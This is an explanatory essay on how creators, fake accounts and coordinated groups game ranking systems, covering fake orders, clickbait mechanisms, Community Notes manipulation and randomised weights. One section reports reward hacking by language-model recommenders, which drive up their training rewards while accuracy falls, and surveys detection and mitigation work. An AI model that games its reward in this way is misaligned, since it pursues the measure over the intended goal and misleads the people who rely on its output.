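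Changing the weight on sales also has an uneven effect. At a very low weight, fake orders aren't worth their cost, so real sales give the platform useful information. As the weight rises, the less popular seller starts faking orders first, and customers are worse off. A still higher weight can lead the popular seller to fake orders too, which pushes the better product back up. If fake orders are cheap enough, both sellers eventually fake them all the time, and their fake orders cancel out, much as the creators' efforts do in *Choosing the Right Weights*.

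Customers do best with an intermediate weight on sales when fake orders are cheap or expensive. When fake orders are moderately expensive, the paper recommends ranking purely on sales, because a high weight gives the popular seller a reason to defend its position. The proof covers a platform that has no information of its own about popularity, and numerical examples show the same pattern for platforms that have some.

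Jin, Yang and Hosanagar's model groups ratings and other measures that rise with sales under "sales", because the same fake order can raise them all. They cite an estimate that sales made up 25% of Alibaba's ranking. If a platform moved ten of those percentage points to review scores, a merchant who buys fake orders with reviews attached would lose very little. Moving the same ten points to something fake orders can't produce would reduce the reward for buying them.

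Counting only recent sales doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an extension of the model, the popular seller fakes less under this rule because the benefit fades sooner, but over some range of costs the less popular seller responds by faking more.

Evidence from real shops doesn't settle how much merchants gain from faking transactions. Jin, Yang and Hosanagar describe two studies with somewhat conflicting results. One found more than 11,000 Taobao sellers faking transactions over two months and concluded that this could greatly improve a seller's reputation. The other followed more than 300,000 products on a large shopping site for three months and found that faking brought more traffic at first but hurt products' performance later.

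### People who act together

Real people can produce several signals at once by forming an engagement group, in which creators agree to like, comment on and share each other's posts. Most of a member's effort goes into joining the group and keeping up with everyone's posts. Once a member has opened a post, liking it and writing "so true" takes only a few more seconds. If the platform starts counting shares as well, a group that doesn't already require sharing can add it to its rules.

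Such groups are hard to remove because their members are real people who also do plenty of ordinary browsing. In a ranker like X's, their likes affect ranking mainly through what the model learns from them. Thirty members may have little influence on a post that thousands of people see, but they could make up most of the early reaction to a post from a small account.

Users also coordinate for reasons other than to increase their own reach. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies people who deliberately engage with content they believe an algorithm suppresses, such as books by marginalised authors. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw.

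Their model explains how this could work. The platform has data on only some of people's reactions and predicts the rest by assuming that a few broad patterns of taste account for them. When its data is limited, it keeps the majority's pattern and drops that of a smaller group with unusual tastes, so members of that group get popular items they don't want. If enough people in the majority rate a niche item more highly than they like it, the platform starts to detect the minority's pattern. But if they inflate their ratings too much, the platform will wrongly classify them as members of the minority and give them worse recommendations too.

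Fedorova and colleagues then simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015 from users' earlier reading. In the altered versions of the data, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by one, three or seven of the target authors. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes could improve significantly, with very little effect on the model's overall accuracy.

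A campaign that included 80% of mainstream readers would be extraordinarily large, so the simulation doesn't show what a few thousand activists could achieve. But it does complicate the idea of gaming, because the participants raised a book's score without improving the book, yet some readers got more suitable recommendations. A defence that discarded all coordinated engagement would prevent that improvement as well as the abuse.

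The platform may also benefit. If its goal is total engagement, the extra activity counts as a gain in the model, whatever the participants really think of the books. Such a platform would therefore have little reason to look for coordinated campaigns, including harmful ones.

### Recommenders that exploit their own rewards

A ranking can also go wrong in this way with no creator or fake user involved. Some newer recommenders are language models that generate the items to recommend. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which uses a formula to assign each output a reward and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) defines reward hacking as a model finding an unintended shortcut to high rewards without learning the behaviour its developers wanted.

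*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines rewards based on an older recommender's scores for how well each generated item suits a user. It describes problems with such rewards in two earlier systems. In tests of ReRe, the rewards rose during training while recommendation accuracy fell. MiniOneRec's developers replaced one part of their reward with such scores, saw accuracy fall, and discussed reward hacking as a possible cause.

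The paper traces part of the problem to an item's average score across all users. Suppose a popular film scores 7 for everyone, while a niche film scores 9 for one user in ten and 2 for the rest. A model that can't identify the niche film's fans will get more reward by recommending the popular film to everyone. Subtracting each film's average score removes this advantage, because the popular film then scores 0 for every user and the niche film scores 6.3 for its fans. The paper found that the average scores contributed to different users getting the same few items, even where the older recommender produced personalised rankings when used directly.

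These results concern a flaw in one part of a reward and do not show a single tactic raising several parts at once. ReRe and MiniOneRec both settled on combined rewards that check whether an item is correct and also penalise errors according to their rank, evidently expecting the combination to work better than the older recommender's scores.

A combination can also create a problem that its parts don't have. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper about training language models in general, defines such hacking as a property of the combined reward. It occurs when whatever maximises the combination is truly worse than some alternative with a lower combined reward. Imagine a feed that can show one of three videos:

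| | Reward for watch time | Reward for shares | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tutorial | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Very good joke | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre clip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Either reward alone would select a video worth 1. Their sum selects the mediocre clip.

MO-GRPO, a training method discussed in the paper, puts each reward on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation within a group of outputs. This stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it doesn't help when rewards rise together. If a shortcut raises three of four equally scaled rewards, those three still make up three-quarters of the total weight.

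Developers can add a penalty for when the model uses a shortcut, though someone has to identify the shortcut first. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward for language models that combines correctness with penalties for exploitation. Such a penalty works like the negative weight on reports in the example of the angry post.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automatic detection on 15,247 training episodes in games, simulated robots and other environments. One of its three case studies was a simulated recommender. The countermeasures made hacking up to 54.6% less frequent under controlled conditions, but Shihab expects them to be harder to use in practice because conditions change, false alarms cause problems and opponents adapt.

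## Rules that require several signals to agree

In a weighted sum, a high value on one signal makes up for a low value on another. Suppose a model predicts how likely people are to click on a video, and how likely those who click are to say it was worth their time. With equal weights, a video that scores 0.9 and 0.1 ties with one that scores 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the two signals gives the videos 0.09 and 0.25, and taking the smaller signal gives them 0.1 and 0.5, so either rule puts the second video well ahead. The product is also the chance that a person who sees the video in the feed will click and then say it was worth their time.

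### Effort moves to the weakest signal

The rule also changes what a creator gains from each kind of work. The first video's creator could raise either signal by 0.1, with these effects on the score:

| Change to the first video | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, from 0.9 to 1.0 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Satisfaction, from 0.1 to 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

If the score is the sum of clicks and satisfaction, the creator will make whichever change is easier, probably a more enticing title. With the product, raising satisfaction increases the score nine times as much as raising clicks by the same amount, and with the minimum, more clicks don't increase it at all.

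Multiplying the signals gives the most reward for raising the weakest one. This helps if the weakest signal is hard to fake, but sometimes it is easy to fake. Suppose a careful documentary with a dull title scores 0.1 on clicks and 0.9 on satisfaction. A small gain in clicks raises the product nine times as much as an equal gain in satisfaction, so the documentary's maker has a stronger reason to try a misleading title than under the sum. Neither rule does much against a tactic that raises every signal, such as a fake account that clicks on a video and then praises it.

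A platform can still weight the signals in a product by raising each one to a power. Ranking by $p_1^{w_1}p_2^{w_2}$ gives the same order as ranking by the weighted sum of logarithms $w_1\log p_1 + w_2\log p_2$. A minimum, unlike a product, requires the signals to be on a common scale. Otherwise, the minimum of a 5% chance of a like and 30 seconds of watch time is 0.05, and the watch time doesn't affect the score.

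Strict rules let rivals do more damage. If a rival's fake complaints push the second video's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.1, its sum falls by 40%, but its product and its minimum both fall by 80%. Prediction errors can do the same harm. A good item that passes each of ten independent checks 95% of the time passes all ten only about 60% of the time. In a sum of ten signals, independent errors partly average out.

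### Comparing the click with what follows it

A consistency check compares what a title promises with what happens after the click, as Facebook has done using the time people spend on an article. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) works out how such a check should behave when creators know about it. The paper uses a bandit model, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and learns from the results.

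Creators in the model report nothing to the platform. Each one chooses a title and a thumbnail at the start, and this choice fixes the item's click rate $s$. The item's value after the click, $v$, is beyond their control. The platform knows neither number and has to estimate both from clicks and from what clickers do next. Creators want as many clicks as possible, while the platform's benefit from each recommendation might be

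$$B(s,v) = sv - \lambda(s-v)^2$$

The second term penalizes a mismatch between the click rate and the value, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The platform does best when the click rate is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda})\,v$. With $\lambda = 5$, that is 1.1 times the value, so the platform benefits from slightly flattering titles but not from extreme ones.

Putting the penalty into the ranking score doesn't stop clickbait. Suppose the best item has a value of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.7. The best item gives the platform a benefit of 0.67 at its ideal click rate of 0.88, and 0.60 if its creator pushes the click rate to 1. The runner-up gives at most 0.51, so the best item's creator can use the most extreme clickbait and still rank first. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that even a platform that knows every click rate and value, and always picks the item with the highest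 benefit, loses a fixed amount per recommendation this way.

The UCB-S mechanism adds the threat of permanent exclusion. In each round it recommends the item with the highest optimistic estimate of value, then updates the margins of error around that item's click rate and value. It excludes the item if no click rate within the first margin would be ideal for any value within the second. A title that attracts too few clicks for the item's value can also lead to exclusion. If every item has been excluded, UCB-S picks among them all at random. A creator who chooses the ideal click rate is almost certain to avoid exclusion.

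The margins are wide at first. In a run of 50,000 recommendations, the formula gives a click rate a margin of ±0.47 after 100 showings, which would exclude almost no one, and just under ±0.05 after 10,000. A creator whom the system recommends often therefore has little room to exaggerate, and also has the most to lose from exclusion. In every equilibrium, the best creator's click rate differs from the ideal by an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$, where $K$ is the number of creators and $T$ the number of recommendations. Creators of weaker items can exaggerate more, up to a limit that grows with the gap between their item and the best one, but the system rarely recommends them.

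The platform's total loss then grows roughly with $\sqrt{KT}$, so making a hundred times as many recommendations raises the loss only about tenfold. No mechanism can do much better in the worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated four creators with values from 0.675 to 0.75. All four began with a click rate of 1 and, after each of 20 periods of 50,000 recommendations, moved it in whichever direction seemed to bring more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best creator settled close to the ideal click rate and the others stayed further above it, as the theory predicts. Under a standard bandit algorithm, all four stayed close to 1. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first, because it excluded all four creators and had to choose at random, but it did much better once they had adapted.

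The result depends on the platform observing an item's true value after each click. If it observed watch time instead, a creator could stretch the opening of a video until the watch time matched what the title promised. Creators in the model also choose their titles only once, and the paper leaves open whether the mechanism works when they can change them later.

Permanent exclusion would help saboteurs, whom the model leaves out. A rival could pay people to click on an honest video and leave at once. The click rate would rise and the average value after a click would fall, so the video would look exactly like clickbait.

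### Gates and penalties

A penalty subtracts from a post's score, so a creator can offset it by raising other signals. With X's August weights, a 0.1% chance of a report takes 0.234 points off a post, but raising the chance of a reply by about 5 percentage points restores them. A gate that rejected every post with more than a 0.1% chance of a report would prevent this.

A platform can apply a gate before or after scoring. A gate before scoring runs on every candidate, so it must use little computation, but it can remove bad data that would otherwise distort the scores of good items. After scoring, only the leading items remain, so the platform can run a slower check on each. X runs its visibility checks after scoring.

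A gate gives creators a reason to meet its threshold but not to exceed it. Users' patience has the same effect in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, where creators add tricks that take no effort until users are barely willing to stay. A gate therefore limits how bad an item can be, but any reward for exceeding the threshold has to come from the ranking rule.

Measurement errors matter most near the threshold. Suppose a platform requires a satisfaction score of 0.4 and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. An item whose true score is 0.45 fails 31% of the time, and one whose true score is 0.35 passes just as often. UCB-S avoids most wrongful rejections by rejecting an item only when the evidence is clear, but this lets more bad items through while the evidence accumulates.

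### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards agreement between people rather than between behaviours. It favours items approved by users who normally disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. The system decides which notes the public sees rather than ordering a feed, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can test attacks on the real algorithm.

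Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe how it works. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient the user is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a single opinion scale, and their product is high when both lie on the same side. $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness once the other terms are accounted for, and X displays a note if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

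The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics. It estimates all these numbers at once by matrix factorisation, which finds the set that best reproduces the ratings. In practice, the line usually corresponds to left and right. The method also penalises large values, and the penalty on $i_n$ is five times as heavy as the penalty on $f_n$. When one faction likes a note, placing the note near that faction therefore accounts for the votes with a smaller penalty than giving it a high helpfulness score would.

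The hypothetical example below shows the effect. Each rater's position on the line is fixed at 0.8 or −0.8, all raters have average leniency, and $\mu$ is 0.17. The penalties are the published values, 0.15 and 0.03 per rating.

| Ten ratings | Share rating it helpful | Note's score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten helpful, all from one side | 100% | 0.19 | No |
| Eight helpful from one side, two not helpful from the other | 80% | 0.29 | No |
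| Eight helpful from one side, two helpful from the other | 100% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Five helpful from each side | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |

Ten supporters from one side leave the note far below the threshold, and adding a thousand more from the same position would hardly change that. Two supporters from the other side are enough to lift it well above. This makes the rule less strict than a minimum, and it makes a few votes from the other side extremely valuable. In this example, ten supporters nearer the centre, at 0.4, would give the note a score of 0.43 with no support from the other side. X now also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

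The original system combined this score with a filter on raters. It ran the factorisation once and gave the notes provisional labels. It then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This removed roughly half of the raters and ratings before the final run.

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in December 2021 to compare bridging with a simple rule that required 84% of raters to call a note helpful. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and those who saw notes chosen by the simple rule were 22% less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes as more helpful by about 10 percentage points and Democrats by about 3. The researchers used this survey to choose among eight algorithms, so the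 winning algorithm's 41% is probably too high. In a second survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. Neither survey tested how well bridging resists manipulation.

### Faking agreement

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied in *Gaming Consensus* whether a small group could imitate both sides. An account's position depends entirely on its past ratings, so an attacker can give it any useful position. The researchers trained a small model to predict a note's position and score from its text. Each fake account then rated existing notes as a person with the chosen opinions would. In a simulation, 100 accounts with 100 ratings each reached positions between about −0.4 and 0.4. In the second phase of the attack, accounts from both sides rate the target note helpful.

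The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many added ratings each would need to pass the bar. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could lift over it:

| Note's starting score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
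| Below 0.40 (all that fall short) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline result is that 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be promoted, but this assumes accounts at positions that real users hold and the simulated accounts never reached. For the positions the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Mediocre notes near the threshold were easy to promote, but very bad notes were almost impossible to promote.

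The attack costs only about $30.50 for ten ratings, because each account needs a phone plan at about $3 a month and each rating takes 5 cents of labour. An attacker could also use the same accounts on other notes.

Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line to its ratings across the opinion scale and taking the line's height at the centre. Suppose all the raters so far sit at −0.5 and call a note helpful. If someone at −1 then calls it unhelpful, the line has to climb steeply between the two points, so it is higher than before when it reaches the centre.

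These figures come from the factorisation alone, and X has several other defences. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both make it harder to reuse fake accounts. Requiring support from both sides hardly affects this attack, which is designed to supply it. Notes that reach the public also attract new ratings, so a bad one may not stay up for long.

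The paper also describes a new defence that X introduced before publication, though it includes no direct reply from X. Attackers choose which notes to rate, so X now recalculates each score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost of one note from $30 to about $3,000. That estimate comes from the paper's cost model, not from attacks on the new defence.

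Note writers can also adapt to the rule without fake accounts. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 automated writers between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0% reached public display, more than double the rate for notes by people. Display rates alone can't show whether the automated writers write better notes, choose easier posts to correct, or have become good at wording that offends nobody.

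### Voting good notes down

A note needs support from both sides to appear, so one side may be able to block it alone. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. Each data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

The algorithm hid many good notes even when every rater was honest. In most conditions, more than 40% of the helpful notes never appeared, and the share passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Usually, less than 20% of the unhelpful notes appeared. Wojcik and colleagues had tuned the system this way because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

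The researchers then added bad raters who voted against notes they recognised as helpful. The gate on raters removed most of them while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they had shifted the consensus so far that the gate no longer identified them, and no helpful notes appeared. Bad raters who attacked only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress every helpful note of that kind, and notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. In the most polarised conditions, 5% was enough to suppress nine in ten.

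More than 1.1 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so 12% of raters would be about 138,000 people. No small group could break the whole system that way. But the simulated bad raters spread their votes over randomly assigned notes, whereas a real campaign can send all its members to one note. The simulation doesn't show how many people that would take.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, contributors with views similar to its author's supported it more, and those with opposing views voted against it more. The researchers estimate that the opposing votes contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes on health and politics, and on posts by influential users,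 were more likely to disappear. Some of the votes may have been coordinated, but honest disagreement among people who saw the note for the first time would produce the same pattern.

Journalists have found clearer signs of organisation. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's X posts as unhelpful. The note had earned helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it, and it lost that status after about a day. CJR found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked to remove notes from Conservative posts during the 2024 UK election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected, and an unusually high share of the notes on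 84 tweets disappeared.

Neither investigation shows what would have happened without the campaign. Contested notes often lose their status anyway, and five votes could decide the outcome only for notes already close to the threshold. X did not respond to either outlet before publication.

According to CJR, X was also testing a related idea on ordinary posts in June 2025, by highlighting those that appeal to people who usually disagree. A faction could deny a post this extra attention by withholding its likes, but the post could still reach its author's followers, whereas a note that fails the agreement test is never shown to the public.

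## Rotating, randomising or hiding the weights

Adding signals, multiplying them and requiring opponents to agree all leave creators with a fixed rule to study. A platform can also change the weights from time to time, or keep them secret. It has four main ways to do this, which differ in what a creator knows while making a post:

| Practice | What the creator knows | How the creator can respond |
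|---|---|---|
| Published rotation | The current weights and the date of the next change | Save posts that invite replies for weeks when replies count most |
| Unannounced change | The old weights, or a good guess at them | Follow the old rule until results drop, then experiment |
| Random draw | The possible weights and their odds, but not the outcome | Spread effort across signals, or bet on one |
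| Fixed but secret weights | Little at first | Copy posts that do well |

A reward scheme is opaque if the people it scores are uncertain about its weights when they choose their effort. A published rotation is therefore not opaque, and it may invite a new kind of gaming, in which people time their work to catch a temporarily high reward. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) counts such timing as gaming and cites evidence of it from salespeople, software vendors and airlines.

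Jeremy Bentham made the case for uncertainty in 1830, arguing that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues also describe the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, which published its weights: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for faculty resources. Schools cut full-time places to raise their median test scores, created jobs for their own graduates, and advertised their research to the magazine. In 2010, *U.S. News* said it would stop disclosing some details of its method.

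### Two tasks and a coin toss

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. Here there are two, and the employer wants a reasonable amount of both. Each worker finds one task cheaper, but only the worker knows which. For someone who prefers task 1, efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ have a personal cost of

$$\tfrac12(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$$

where $\lambda > 1$ is how many times as costly the other task is. Gaming here means neglecting the costlier task.

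If the employer pays the same known rate for both tasks, each worker does only the one that takes them less effort. Paying $\lambda$ times as much for task 2 would make a worker who prefers task 1 willing to do both. However, a worker who prefers task 2 would find that contract even more attractive and do only task 2. The paper proves that no menu of known linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

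The employer can instead toss a coin between two pay rules after the worker has chosen how to divide the effort:

$$w = \alpha + \beta x_1 + k\beta x_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad w = \alpha + \beta x_2 + k\beta x_1$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are noisy measures of effort, $\alpha$ is fixed pay, and $k$ sets how much the less favoured task earns compared with the other. A worker who does only task 1 earns well on one side of the coin and badly on the other. Doing some of task 2 evens out the pay, so it works as insurance. Workers who do some of each choose efforts that differ by

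$$e_{\text{cheap}} - e_{\text{costly}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

where $r$ measures aversion to risk. Suppose the costlier task costs 1.2 times as much, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, so that only the task the coin favours earns anything. The paper's equations then give these efforts:

| Risk aversion | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
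| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The worker with a risk aversion of 4 spreads effort between the tasks and earns either 0.23 or 0.19, an average of 0.209. Working equally hard on only the easier task would earn either 0.45 or nothing, an average of 0.227. The worker accepts the lower average because that gamble is worth only 0.136 to someone this averse to risk.

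A worker who doesn't mind risk does only the cheaper task, exactly as under a known rate of 0.5 for each.

The employer has to compensate workers for the risk. The coin toss adds little risk in this example, because workers who spread their effort earn nearly the same either way. Measurement error adds more, because pay depends on one measure at a time and the errors can't average out. If the errors are unrelated, compensating workers for this risk costs twice as much as under known rates of 0.5. Raising $k$ reduces this cost, but it also weakens workers' incentive to do both tasks.

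### When uncertainty helps an employer

Some known contract always beats the coin toss if the employer can tell which task a worker finds easier, because the employer can then tailor the rates. The same holds if workers find both tasks equally hard, unless the errors in the two measures are perfectly correlated. A known contract is also better if workers mind risk too little to do any of the harder task, since under the coin toss the employer then pays for risk without getting balance. Finally, a known contract is better if the employer doesn't value balance enough, which in the model means that an extra unit of the neglected task is worth at most $\lambda$ times as much as an extra unit of the other.

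Ederer and colleagues also find three settings where a well-designed coin toss beats every known linear contract, provided the employer values balance enough. In the first, workers have only a slight preference between the tasks, so a little uncertainty is enough to change their behaviour. In the second, workers are very averse to risk and the measures are precise. In the third, the errors in the two measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated, so spreading pay over both does little to reduce risk. In each setting, the employer's profit approaches what it would be if the employer knew every worker's preference. The proofs cover extreme cases, but the numerical examples show the same pattern at less extreme values.

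The restriction to linear contracts matters because, without it, the employer could use a known nonlinear contract that gives workers the same incentives for less money by avoiding the risk from the coin toss. The paper sets such contracts aside as hard to describe and understand. In a feed, however, multiplying two signals is nonlinear but easy to explain, and it rewards balance without a random draw. A platform that wants creators to stop neglecting one signal should probably try multiplication first.

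The outcome is the same whether the employer commits beforehand to choosing the rule by coin toss or picks it while the worker is choosing efforts. If the employer waits to see the results, effort becomes more balanced and the worker bears less risk, because the task the worker neglects is more likely to be the one that counts. A platform could also wait to see which signal creators had inflated and then reduce its weight, but creators would have to trust the platform not to use that freedom against people it disliked.

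Uncertainty can also lower total effort. In the worked example, the worker with a risk aversion of 4 puts in 0.42 units in total, compared with 0.50 when the rate for each task is known to be 0.5. In a feed, this drop would help if creators cut back on tricks but hurt if they spent less time checking facts.

### Creators with many posts

No published experiment appears to have tested opaque weights on creators in a live feed, so applying the model to creators is an inference. The main difficulty in applying it is that creators usually earn their living from many posts.

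If the platform draws new weights for every post, good and bad luck largely cancel out over a month. In the model, a worker with risk aversion $r$ whose pay is split equally across $n$ independent draws acts like someone with risk aversion $r/n$. With four draws, the worker in the example with a risk aversion of 4 would behave like the one with a risk aversion of 1. With ten, all the effort would go back to the easier task. Random weights would then affect creators much as fixed average weights do. Luck would average out even faster with a separate draw for each viewer, because a single post may reach thousands of people.

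The way feeds allocate attention weakens the incentive further. Ederer and colleagues explain that random weights wouldn't encourage balance in an earlier model where each task either succeeds or fails, even among people who dislike risk. Effort in that model changes the chance of a reward but not its size, so spreading effort across tasks doesn't protect anyone from risk. Creators face much the same situation when a post either reaches the top of the feed or disappears.

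The two-creator model in *Choosing the Right Weights* has this kind of prize because only one item ranks first. The table below is an illustration, not a published result. It extends the earlier example, in which two signals are equally informative but one is four times as hard to game.

| How the platform sets the weights | Average gaming cost per creator | Chance that the better item ranks first |
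|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, known | 0.0091 | 0.84 |
| Published rotation, one signal at a time | 0.0151 | 0.76 |
| Random draw of one signal, after creators choose their effort | 0.0075 | 0.76 |
| Robust signal alone, known | 0.0060 | 0.76 |

Published rotation does worst because creators can put full effort into whichever signal currently counts. With a random draw, creators put half as much effort into each signal. This cuts the waste on each signal to a quarter, but they now have to prepare for both, so the total waste is halved. Ranking on one signal at a time still loses the accuracy that comes from combining them. The platform would do better to use the robust signal alone, which picks the better item just as often and causes less gaming.

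Choosing randomly between milder weightings of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 keeps almost all the accuracy, but results in as much gaming as known equal weights. In this case, random weights discourage gaming only if they vary enough to harm the ranking.

Randomising is more promising when one measure is expensive to collect but hard to fake. A platform can't ask viewers to evaluate every post, but it could survey them about a random few and give the answers a lot of weight. Creators wouldn't know which posts it would check, so even those who don't mind risk would have some reason to satisfy viewers. Ederer and colleagues show that rewarding a random subset of tasks can work when monitoring all of them costs too much. Choosing randomly between clicks and replies doesn't have this benefit, since creators can fake both.

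### Changing the weights before creators catch up

A platform could draw one set of weights at random for everyone and keep it for a month. All of a creator's posts that month would be ranked with the same weights, so the creator would find it harder to average out the risk of a bad draw. But the creator would also have a month to work out the weights.

How long that takes depends on how much data the creator has. Suppose the standard deviation of the audience for one person's posts equals the average. The creator needs about 16 posts in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new format doubles the average audience. Detecting a 20% gain takes about 390 posts in each. Someone who posts once a day would need about a month for the first test and more than two years for the second. A marketing firm with 500 clients could collect enough posts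 for either test within days.

Changing the weights monthly might leave individual creators unsure what the ranking rewards, while large operators adapt quickly. Unannounced changes also don't immediately reduce wasted effort, because creators keep asking for replies until they notice that replies no longer count. Those who notice first gain an advantage.

X, by contrast, publishes each change, so anyone who reads summaries such as Mick's can know the current weights almost immediately, though creators may not know what X will do next. According to Mick, X's weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, then to −55.72 in a later release. He posted his reading of that last change the next day.

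The new figures are also easy to misread because only the relative sizes of the weights matter in a sum, and the weight on a like rose too, from 0.5 in August to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" grew, but it fell from 86.4 times the weight on a like in August to 78.7 times in the later release. The weight on copying a link stayed at 20, which was 40 times the weight on a like in August and about 28 times in the later release.

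### Random places for new pages

Platforms also randomise the order of results to find out whether new items are any good, a purpose unrelated to gaming. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) worried that search engines that rank by popularity keep good new pages from becoming popular. They proposed that the search engine keep its top results in place. Each later position would go, with a small probability, to a page chosen at random from a pool of new ones, and otherwise to the next page in the normal order.

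If the search engine fixes only the top result and gives each position below it a 10% chance of showing a new page, the first ten results contain about one new page on average. That page gets a chance to earn clicks, but it takes exposure from pages that users already like. In simulations, a modest amount of randomness improved the average quality of the pages people visited.

The researchers also built a website with several thousand jokes and quotations and ran a 45-day study with 962 volunteers. One group saw items in order of popularity, while the other also saw new items just below position 20. The share of votes that called an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group. Because the position was fixed, the study tested the effect of giving new items a better place, not of placing them randomly. Pandey and colleagues recommended random positions for a search engine because users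 might learn to skip a fixed one.

None of this work tested manipulation. Random promotion could even help spammers, because every new page gets a chance of being promoted. Suppose the pool contains 90 honest pages and 10 spam pages, so spam gets 10% of the promoted places. If a spammer adds 900 more pages, spam gets 91%. X's boost for little-seen posts from small accounts carries a similar risk. Mick reports that it applies to accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers and now reaches only people who read the post's language. Neither limit would stop someone from opening many small accounts.

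To discourage gaming, a platform would have to add randomness to the ranking of all items. In the two-creator model with known equal weights, suppose the platform adds enough noise to double the typical error in the difference between the two scores. Each creator's gaming cost falls from 0.0091 to 0.0048 because a small boost is less likely to decide the order. But the better item ranks first only 69% of the time, down from 84%.

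### What happened after X published its weights

The code that Twitter released in 2023 was incomplete. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called it highly redacted, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives two weights from the older system, about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the tweet's author responds to. A blog is a weak source for exact figures, but a large bonus for answering replies would have been an obvious target for gaming.

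The published weights were also hard to keep current. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, X never updated the 2023 code as promised, although the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had noted one early change to the weights file. PPC Land reported that in January 2026 Elon Musk promised a new release, followed by others every four weeks. X (2026) described an update on 15 May that let outsiders run the system end to end, but a copy of the project's page from that time shows only three recorded changes. Antipov reported that X released the working weights on 13 August.

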